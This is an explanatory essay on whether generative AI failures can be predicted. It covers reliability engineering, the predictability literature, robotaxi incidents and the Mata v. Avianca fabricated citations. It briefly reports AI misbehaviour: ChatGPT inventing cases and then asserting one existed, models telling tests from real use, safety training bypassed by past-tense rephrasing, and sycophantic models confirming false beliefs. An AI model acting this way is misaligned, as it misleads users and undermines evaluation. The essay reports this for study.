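# Whether Generative AI's Failures in New Domains Can Be Predicted

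## The claim and what counts as predicting a failure

Generative AI produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code. Its best-known form is the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The term also covers agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line or a database to carry out a task over many steps. Companies, public bodies and private users have used these systems in law, medicine, software and many other fields, and the systems have made mistakes in all of them. Regulators and buyers would like to predict these mistakes, but people disagree about how far that is possible.

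Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who joined the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as senior safety adviser in late 2021, gave one of the plainest negative answers. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2023, Cummings drew five lessons from that job. In one of them, Cummings warned that as other kinds of AI enter society, regulators and standards bodies must understand that "AI failure modes will not follow a predictable path".

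Cummings reasons from how the systems work. A language model guesses which words come next from its training data. A self-driving car makes similar guesses about the road ahead, having learned from labelled pictures of cars, pedestrians and trees. Because "not every possibility can be modeled", the ways these systems fail are "extremely hard to predict". A car may drive a given road one way in the morning and quite another way in the afternoon, possibly because the sun has moved, and a language model's reply can change when a user reorders the words of a request. Cummings also cites phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason, as a failure that nobody had anticipated.

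The article contains both the claim "extremely hard to predict" and the stronger claim "will not follow a predictable path". Cummings also made a prediction, writing that neural networks struggle with basic operations when the world does not match their training data, and that the same "will be true for LLMs [large language models] and other forms of generative AI". Cummings was thus confident about a general cause of failure but sceptical about foreseeing the forms it would take.

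In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings extends the argument from roads to weapons, asking governments to keep generative AI away from weapons until researchers can model and predict hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that such models produce. Park (2026) likewise warns that AI-enabled systems may fail in "unpredictable, unreproducible, and unexplainable ways" where the stakes are high.

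### Failure modes and new domains

The phrase "failure mode" comes from a reliability engineering procedure called failure mode and effects analysis. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* traces the procedure to the US military of the 1940s and its first formal document to 1949. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, also counts from 1949 but notes that the literature disagrees about both the year and the inventor. The analyst records what each item in a design is for, how it could fail, and how the failure would affect the item, the assembly around it and the whole system. For example, a rubber seal in an aircraft's brake line can leak. The pressure in the hose then drops, the left wheel does not brake, and the aircraft drifts sideways as it lands.

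The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a failure mode as "the manner by which a failure is observed". The aim is to identify every failure mode in a design early enough to change it. A further step, criticality analysis, ranks each failure mode by severity and probability. Engineers therefore had separate procedures for listing the ways a thing can fail and for estimating how often it will.

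The 1980 standard excludes software. Engineers have since written versions for software, but the method relies on a list of parts with known functions, and a language model has no such list. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together. In these terms, Cummings claims that no one can fill in the worksheet for AI before the failures happen.

A failure mode of generative AI is a distinct way it goes wrong, such as inventing a source. A domain is a field of use with its own tasks, users and consequences. Moving a system into a new domain usually brings distribution shift, a difference between the inputs developers trained or tested it on and those it receives in use. Cummings's article gives the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that learns to detect one city's buses, moves to a city with different buses, and probably gets worse at detecting them. Someone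 who knows about the move can expect trouble with buses, but it is harder to predict what the cars will do when they misjudge one.

### Kind, task, rate and run

Whether a failure was predictable depends on what one wanted to know about it. Predicting the kind means saying in advance that a failure mode will occur, without saying where or how often. Everyone in an office can do this for the photocopier, because they know it will jam some day. Predicting the task means saying in advance which tasks or questions an AI model will get wrong, just as a technician knows that the photocopier jams on thick card and double-sided jobs. Predicting the rate means saying in advance how often the failure will occur in use, which the office can do from a service log that records a jam about once in 400 jobs. Predicting the run means saying in advance whether one particular attempt will fail. The office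 can't do this from the log, which shows only that the next job has about a one in 400 chance of jamming.

If a firm moves its copier to a damp basement, the copier will still jam, probably still on thick card, but the old jam rate will no longer be a useful guide. A clerk who hears the rollers grinding may correctly predict that the current job will jam without knowing the monthly rate. This difference matters for decisions about AI because a regulator weighing a licence mostly needs the failure rate, while a lawyer about to file a brief needs to know whether the AI made errors in that brief.

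*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research programme under that name, defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. People can anticipate these without predicting the system's exact output. A company that orders a marketing speech from a language model may want the wording to surprise it, but it needs to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offence and sell the product.

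The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys but differ in how predictable their failures are. Car A does worse as roads get more winding, and car B as fog gets thicker, so one measurement is enough to forecast how either will do. Forecasting cars C and D takes both measurements, and the failures of E and F show no simple pattern in either. Judged by their average alone, the six cars are equally good, but a passenger can plan around the weaknesses of A and has to take a chance with F. A car like A is still useful inside what the paper calls its "validity envelope", the conditions under which a forecaster can expect it to work.

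The paper also gives a formula. In its simplest form, unpredictability is

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the task, s the system and u the user. V is the validity of the result, and v is the value that V turns out to have. The forecaster's model p̂ gives probabilities for V, and S is a penalty that grows as those probabilities stray from the outcome. E averages the penalty over many cases, and the minimum is the average penalty of the best forecaster in F, the set of forecasting methods that a given budget allows. Two consequences bear on Cummings's claim. Unpredictability depends on F, so a failure that one observer can't predict may be predictable to another with better data. Some unpredictability can also remain even for a perfect forecaster. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the best forecast is 0.7, but its average squared error is still 0.7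 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21, because knowing the exact probability doesn't reveal how the next toss will land.

### Why failures might be unforeseeable

The most familiar argument for Cummings's side is that nobody can enumerate the inputs. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), describes what it calls a paradoxical combination. A model's overall loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but its specific abilities, inputs and outputs are harder to predict. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day.

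Their clearest figures concern three-digit addition by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. The curve of overall loss was smooth and showed no sign of the jump. This is evidence only about forecasting the next, larger model, because once a model exists, its developer can test it on addition.

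Open-ended use is a more lasting difficulty, because developers can test only what someone thinks to test. Ganguli and colleagues point to AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Its makers had fine-tuned the model for the game by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, so a product that seemed to have one purpose still had the full range of GPT-3.

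A different argument is that models with the same good test score can behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a model's rank on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated ones.

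The same thing happened with medical images. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and differed only in the random starting values of their fine-tuning. The models' performance varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers also checked how well two of the models' stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two models' results were very similar on the four familiar camera types but differed on the fifth.

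These were classifiers from 2020, not today's generative models, and their results can also be read more optimistically. Average accuracy on the pixelated images was 19.7%, and all 50 classifiers had lost more than 50 points, so the differences between them were small compared with the drop they shared. Testing one classifier on pixelated images would have been enough to predict the drop in the other 49 to within a few points. An AI company's customers also mostly use the same few released models, rather than each receiving one trained from a new random seed. The variation between seeds that D'Amour and colleagues describe therefore matters most when the company replaces one version with the next.

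### Why they might be foreseeable

The main reason to expect failures to repeat across domains is that many applications use the same few models. If lawyers, doctors and programmers all use one model, they are all exposed to its weaknesses, so a fault found in one domain may also appear in the others. AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, is some evidence of this, since anyone who knew the model's faults already had a rough list of what might go wrong in the game.

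The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives some support to this. Its table of documented reliability problems has only five headings: hallucination, basic reasoning failure, failure on unfamiliar inputs, misuse of tools, and poor coordination among several agents. Under hallucination alone, it lists invented precedents in legal briefs, an invented discount for bereaved airline passengers, and inaccurate medical information. The report adds that agents built on the same underlying model may fail in correlated ways, though evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

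Errors also have causes in training that people can know about beforehand. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers may train a model to predict the next word when they want a product that gives accurate and helpful answers, and the two aims only partly coincide. That gap alone is reason to expect fluent but false statements. D'Amour and colleagues describe a related class of "structural" failures, which identically trained models should share because the fault lies in the data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous before the photographs were taken, so the ink predicted cancer well in training but would be missing when the classifier had to make the diagnosis itself.

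Both arguments can be right because they concern different levels of detail. Five broad categories may cover most failures without letting a hospital predict which patients will get bad advice.

### What tests before release can tell

Developers test models before releasing them, and reliable tests would largely settle whether failures can be predicted. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in these tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Some tests fail to measure the intended ability, for instance when a model can use a shortcut to reach the right multiple-choice answer. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. No set of tests covers every way to phrase a request, and researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

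One of the studies they cite shows this gap. Researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, confirming users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. On standard benchmarks they scored about as well as the more reliable models. These kinds of error were already known, but the benchmarks missed the large increase in their rate that came from giving the models a manner many businesses might want.

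The same authors largely agree with Cummings on the narrower question, writing that even developers often cannot anticipate specific failure modes or show that they will not occur. They also report that many failures, including hallucinations, have generally become less likely. A forecast of the failure rate can therefore become outdated as the systems improve.

### Foresight and hindsight

A fair test of Cummings's claim uses documents written before the failure to check whether anyone predicted it, and whether they specified the kind of failure, the task, the failure rate or the particular run. It also matters who made the prediction, because a warning in a research paper shows that a failure was foreseeable but does little for a clinic whose staff never read it.

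*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the contrast with a delivery robot that fails to deliver its parcel. The important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether someone can explain it afterwards. For legal liability, the paper would go further and ask whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm. That question is reasonable for a court, but a historian should be wary of it because a suitable method is easy to conceive once the harm is known. The problem with the surgical ink seems obvious to anyone who has heard the story, but the fact that someone could have warned of it is not evidence that anyone did.

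A written record is biased in the opposite direction. Developers publish only part of what went wrong in their internal tests, as Bengio and colleagues note. They may have expected a failure that surprised the public, so the lack of a published prediction is weak evidence that a failure was unforeseen.

Vague warnings should also count for less. "It will invent court cases when a lawyer asks for precedents" is a more useful prediction than "the system will make mistakes," which always comes true. Misses matter too, because someone who lists 200 possible failures and sees three happen has shown less foresight than the three hits suggest.

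## Self-driving cars, the evidence behind the claim

Cummings's claim rests on a few incidents on American roads between 2021 and 2023. Regulators and the companies have since published enough detail about them to check what engineers had on record beforehand and, in one case, to doubt that the incident happened as Cummings described it.

### Phantom braking

Cummings used phantom braking as an example of an unanticipated failure and wrote in IEEE Spectrum that its cause was "still a mystery". The main evidence of phantom braking was a letter to Tesla dated 4 May 2022, in which NHTSA (2022), the road safety regulator that Cummings had joined, cited 758 reports of unexpected braking in recent Model 3 and Model Y cars. A year later the German newspaper Handelsblatt counted 1,500 complaints about braking in Teslas and 2,400 about sudden acceleration.

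NHTSA had opened an investigation that February. Its *ODI Resume* (2022), a summary by the agency's defects office, listed 354 complaints from the previous nine months. Drivers described hard braking at highway speed, "at random" and often several times in one drive. Hawkins reports in *Tesla's 'phantom braking' problem is getting worse* that drivers had sent in 34 complaints during the 22 months before November 2021, and then 107 in three months. The regulator therefore knew of this kind of failure before the surge, but it could not have predicted from a few dozen complaints that hundreds more were coming.

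NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 because the hazard was low, adding that this was not a finding that no defect exists. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) covers 695,000 cars and identifies no collisions. In the reported incidents, cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. Many drivers reported sunny weather, fast roads and shadows on the road surface, and some of Tesla's data coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

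The cause is clearer than it was in 2023, although the timing doesn't prove that the missing radar was responsible. An engineer who knew of the switch could have expected more false alarms and might even have guessed that shadows would trigger them, which would have been a prediction of the task. NHTSA's file contains no such forecast from before the change.

The 758 reports showed that the problem was real, but without mileage data they couldn't show how often a Tesla brakes for no reason. NHTSA's and Tesla's records eventually held about 25,900 reports between them, excluding duplicates, and drivers had sent only 1,182 of those to NHTSA. The agency also noticed that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so publicity may explain part of the growth in complaints.

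Handelsblatt's other figure, the 2,400 complaints, has had less follow-up. EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NHTSA turned down a petition about unintended acceleration in 2.2 million Teslas because it found no evidence that justified a defect investigation. The petition criticized a design that lets drivers select reverse without pressing the brake, so its rejection doesn't settle whether driving software caused any of the complaints.

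Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had a related fault with a clearer explanation. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard as another road user came up fast behind it. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) gives three possible causes. The software could misjudge where the road user behind was about to go, the sensors could lose precision because that road user was so close, or the car could react wrongly to something ahead. Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but the agency still asked for a recall.

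### Twice the rear-end collisions?

Cummings also wrote that self-driving cars have roughly twice the rate of rear-end collisions that human-driven cars do. The article gives neither the crash counts nor the mileage behind this figure, and it matters whether "rate" means collisions per mile or the share of all crashes. Suppose human-driven cars have 10 crashes per million miles, and other cars hit them from behind in 3 of those. Suppose self-driving cars have 4 crashes per million miles, and other cars hit them from behind in 2.4. The share of crashes that are rear-end collisions would be twice as high for self-driving cars (60% versus 30%), but their rear-end collisions per mile would be a fifth lower.

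*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reported driverless crashes to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. This method needs no mileage data, but it cannot measure crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a crash rate below the human benchmark over about a million driverless miles. Cruise's rate was well above the benchmark over about three-quarters of a million miles, so no single figure for "self-driving cars" could have described both companies.

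A doubled rate of rear-end crashes is hard to believe, at least for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). If Waymo's total crash rate was 32% of the human rate, its rear-end crash rate could be double the human rate only if rear-end crashes made up 16% or less of human drivers' crashes. Yet *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists rear-end collisions among the most common types for human drivers. Minor collisions that are never reported to the police could still follow a different pattern.

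Cummings has continued to discuss crashes in which self-driving cars are struck from behind. *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, a talk by Cummings that used Californian data from 2022 and 2023, has a slide on them. The Cruise recall also supports part of the original complaint, that experts had been too quick to blame the driver behind.

### The articulated bus and the stalled cars

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cummings wrote that the car's model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected correct position data from lidar, a laser sensor. Cummings attributed this explanation to Cruise, but the company's two published accounts describe a different error.

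According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software had recognised that the bus could bend, and it kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* adds that the car hit the bus at about 10 mph, injuring nobody, and that the fleet had driven over a million driverless miles and met buses like this one every day.

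Cummings used the crash to show how a model goes out of date when it meets unfamiliar buses. Cruise reported that the bus was familiar and that a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, had introduced the fault. Cruise had an interest in making the crash look like a rare event, but it gave its account in a formal recall report, with dates and software versions. Cummings's broader point still holds that the car relied on a prediction about something it could no longer detect instead of responding to the slowing bus in front of it.

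Running into the vehicle ahead is the most ordinary kind of crash, and anyone could have listed it as a possible failure. Yet Cummings reports that many experts thought it nearly impossible for a car with lidar, radar and cameras. Nobody seems to have predicted the specific situation, in which an articulated bus hides its own front half from the car and then brakes within a few seconds. Cruise worked out how rare this situation was only after the crash, by simulating it, when its engineers already knew what to simulate.

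The third incident, in which about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and jammed a street, has the best-documented warnings. WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) reports that nearly 60 cars lost contact with a Cruise server over 90 minutes on 28 June 2022. On 18 May the company had lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. That month an anonymous employee wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission that Cruise lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and that the cars blocked traffic, sometimes until a tow truck came. Just over two weeks after the May outage, the commission gave Cruise permission to charge for rides.

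Cummings called the handling of such stops an "unexpected challenge". City officials and the driver trapped between the cars may not have expected it, but the employee had described this kind of failure and had a rough idea of how often it happened. The incident is also weak evidence about AI, because a lost server connection can strand a machine that has no neural network.

### The pedestrian under the car

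A worse accident happened a few months after Cummings's article, on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from the investigation Cruise commissioned. The pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and braking then would have avoided hitting her. The car sent its braking command about half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet, although her lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout.

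The car was carrying out a safety manoeuvre. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software either pulled the car over or kept it stationary, depending on the type of collision, and that it had misclassified this one as a side impact. After three weeks of simulations and searches through old driving data, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that had driven a million miles would have had a 1% to 10% chance of encountering the problem at least once.

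Some Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman, who had the benefit of hindsight, answers that robotaxis must expect accidents that other people start, and should not move after a collision until they have located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. The two positions concern different predictions. Hardly anyone would have predicted the exact sequence of a fleeing driver, a thrown pedestrian and a misread impact, but an analyst asking how pulling over could go wrong only needed to consider that someone might be under the car.

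Koopman also suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. If so, an attempt to fix one failure helped cause another. This is conjecture, and the recalled software dates back to October 2021, before the outages that made the strandings notorious.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began setting off again too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between an existing feature, which kept the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and a release dated 20 August, which changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that release, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way,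 and the car drove on. As with Cruise's articulated bus, a new release had introduced the fault, so the older software's good record gave no warning of it.

Waymo found the first case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring, and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation in response to media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). When Waymo announced a recall in December, it said it believed the fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

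That forecast came from the people who knew the system best, who had already identified the kind of failure and the task, and it was wrong. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

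One of the later cases had a different cause, so even a perfect repair of the August fault might not have prevented it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, as did five other vehicles.

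### A steady crash rate with new failures inside it

Waymo's overall injury-crash rate relative to human drivers has been stable over the same years, so a prediction in 2024 that it would not change would have been very accurate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises the work of Kusano and colleagues (2024), who found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo put the reduction at 82% after about 170 million miles. In June 2026, after more than 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) again reported 82%, along with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries.

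Most of these analyses are the company's own, and the cities and human benchmarks have changed over time. But outside evidence, including the Insurance Institute's study, supports the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, insurance claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than among drivers overall.

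The total number of crashes can stay stable while new kinds of failure keep appearing, because the total adds up many rare failures. A hypothetical fleet might drive 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace at the time of the 170-million-mile update, and have 200 separate failure modes, each of which causes a crash once in 100 million miles. It would have about 416 crashes a year, and chance alone would usually change that number by only about 5%. Yet after six months and 104 million miles, each failure mode would still have a probability of e^(−1.04), or about 35%, of not having appeared, so around 70 of the 200 would still be unseen.

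The sum assumes that failures are independent. But cars that share software and servers can fail together, as Cruise's did in June 2022, so a bad release could change a rate that had been steady for years. Severe crashes are harder to forecast than minor ones because they are rarer, so estimating their rate takes more miles. A forecaster who tracks only crashes would also miss failures that cause no collisions, such as Waymo's school-bus violations in autumn 2025.

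The average can also mislead in a new place. In the Insurance Institute's study, Austin was the one city of four where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Its data stop in 2024, so this has nothing to do with the school-bus release. Actuaries have a standard method for such cases, credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies to robotaxis entering new areas. In its usual form,

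expected local rate = Z × (rate observed locally) + (1 − Z) × (rate observed elsewhere)

where Z rises from 0 towards 1 as local miles accumulate. The method gives a sensible first price for a new city, but it can't identify which failure the city will bring out.

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 involved difficult road conditions that anyone could have listed. On 20 April an empty Waymo car detected floodwater that might be impassable on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for four years. In the other recall, NHTSA warned that Waymo's cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. In both cases Waymo first restricted where the cars could drive. It could do this before repairing the software because it now knew which conditions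 were dangerous.

### How far the analogy holds

Cummings has become more specific about which failures to expect. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) predicts that AI in weapons will show the same problems as self-driving cars, including hallucinations, poor handling of uncertainty and planning failures. This is a forecast of sorts, but Cummings still insists that only real-world testing can uncover latent failures. *Are We There Yet?*, an undated set of slides by Cummings, acknowledges "Impressive Progress" in self-driving but calls cars that rely on cameras alone "a non-starter".

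Some lessons from cars may apply to language models. Both kinds of system can act on a plausible guess when better evidence is available, as the Cruise car did behind the bus. Developers of both release new versions, which can bring back solved problems or create new ones. The school-bus case shows that a failure can happen again after it is patched, because the same bad outcome can have several causes, including a person giving the wrong answer.

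However, the physical setting makes a large difference. A car's sensors can reveal errors in its software's predictions, provided the software uses the sensor data properly. A language model working from text alone has no such check unless someone connects it to a source of facts. A car also has to act in fractions of a second, whereas a person can often read a language model's answer before relying on it and may catch the failure in that run.

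One advantage of self-driving cars is that companies can limit where and when they operate. Waymo's system is Level 4, meaning it drives without human help but only in approved areas and conditions. When floods became a problem, Waymo could take certain roads out of service the same day. A general chatbot is harder to restrict, as the players of AI Dungeon showed.

The biggest difference between robotaxis and language models is in the records. Robotaxi companies know how far their cars have driven, and a federal order requires them to report crashes. Waymo updates its public safety figures in step with those reports. The system has gaps. Cruise's first two reports on the October 2023 accident left out the dragging, as Koopman points out, and press coverage, rather than these reports, prompted the school-bus investigation. Still, outsiders can use the records to calculate crashes per mile.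 The developer of a language model can count requests, but a request for a limerick carries a very different risk from a request for a drug dose, and a wrong answer doesn't leave the kind of visible damage that shows a crash happened.

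## Invented citations in court filings

Court filings are one of the few places where a language model's mistakes enter the public record. When a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, the opposing side has strong reason to look it up, and the judge may then describe the error in a written opinion. Castel (2023) did so in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* for *Mata v. Avianca*, the first such case to become widely known. The opinion shows what the lawyers asked the model, what it answered and when they should have noticed the problem.

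### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governed his claim. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Steven Schwartz did the research, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting filing without reading any of the cases it cited.

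Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal decisions. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and took it for a "super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the convention's deadline for suing, and it gave a general answer that cited no cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings in federal cases and "more cases", ChatGPT described decisions that no court had issued.

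The lawyers cited these decisions in a filing on 1 March. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of them. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and LoDuca filed excerpts that Schwartz had put together. ChatGPT had invented six of the decisions. They had docket numbers, citations in the proper form and the names of real judges, but their text didn't make sense. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as Susan Varghese's claim over a death and turns into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as a precedent.

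Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, the reply was that it "does indeed exist". He admitted on 25 May that the cases had come from ChatGPT. On 22 June Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and said the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth when Avianca first questioned the cases.

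Schwartz testified that he believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases". Researchers already knew that language models make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a classification of hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. Such classifications separate answers that contradict the user's prompt from answers that contradict the training data or the outside world, and an invented precedent belongs to the second group. But a lawyer could have heard a general warning about plausible falsehoods without realizing that a citation with a volume and page number might be one of them.

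### Why a model invents facts

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer a mathematical reason to expect such errors. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Their argument concerns base models, which have learned from a large body of text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Suppose a base model generated only true statements. One could then use it to sort true statements from false ones, by calling a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Generating true statements is in this sense at least as hard as sorting them, so where sorting fails, generation will fail too. In symbols,

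err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_sort is the share of statements it wrongly sorts as true or false when half are true and half are random falsehoods. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, which is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Base models tend to be well calibrated because if scaling their higher probabilities up or down would improve their predictions of text, training would already have made that change.

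Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate how often a birthday will be new to the model. It uses the share of items seen exactly once to approximate the chance that the next item will be new. If the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source should concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. If the model names a date as readily for these people as for everyone else, it will almost always be wrong about them.

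The exact result subtracts some small corrections. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. In the example, s is 20%, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong, even if its training data contained no errors.

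The volume and page number of a court decision are about as arbitrary as a birthday, and few texts mention an obscure decision more than once or twice. ChatGPT's citation for *Varghese* had the right form, but the volume and page it gave belong to a different case. The theory also explains why models rarely get famous facts, such as Einstein's birthday, wrong. A lawyer looking for support on an unusual point is likely to be asking about decisions that few texts mention.

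Kalai and Vempala published a first version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (November 2023). The paper mentions the fined lawyers, so it explains *Mata* after the event and can count as a forecast only for what came later. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that hallucinations must occur from the claim about their rate. It also points out that the general bound becomes uninformative once the training data are large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how likely different facts are. The theory is therefore better evidence that models will invent facts than of how often they will do so.

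It also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. They argue that models still hallucinate because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by replying "I don't know." Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for that reply.

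They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 0.9, the model loses 9 points for a mistake. The same guess would then score 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 on average, so the model would do better to answer "I don't know."

### Predicting errors from the training task

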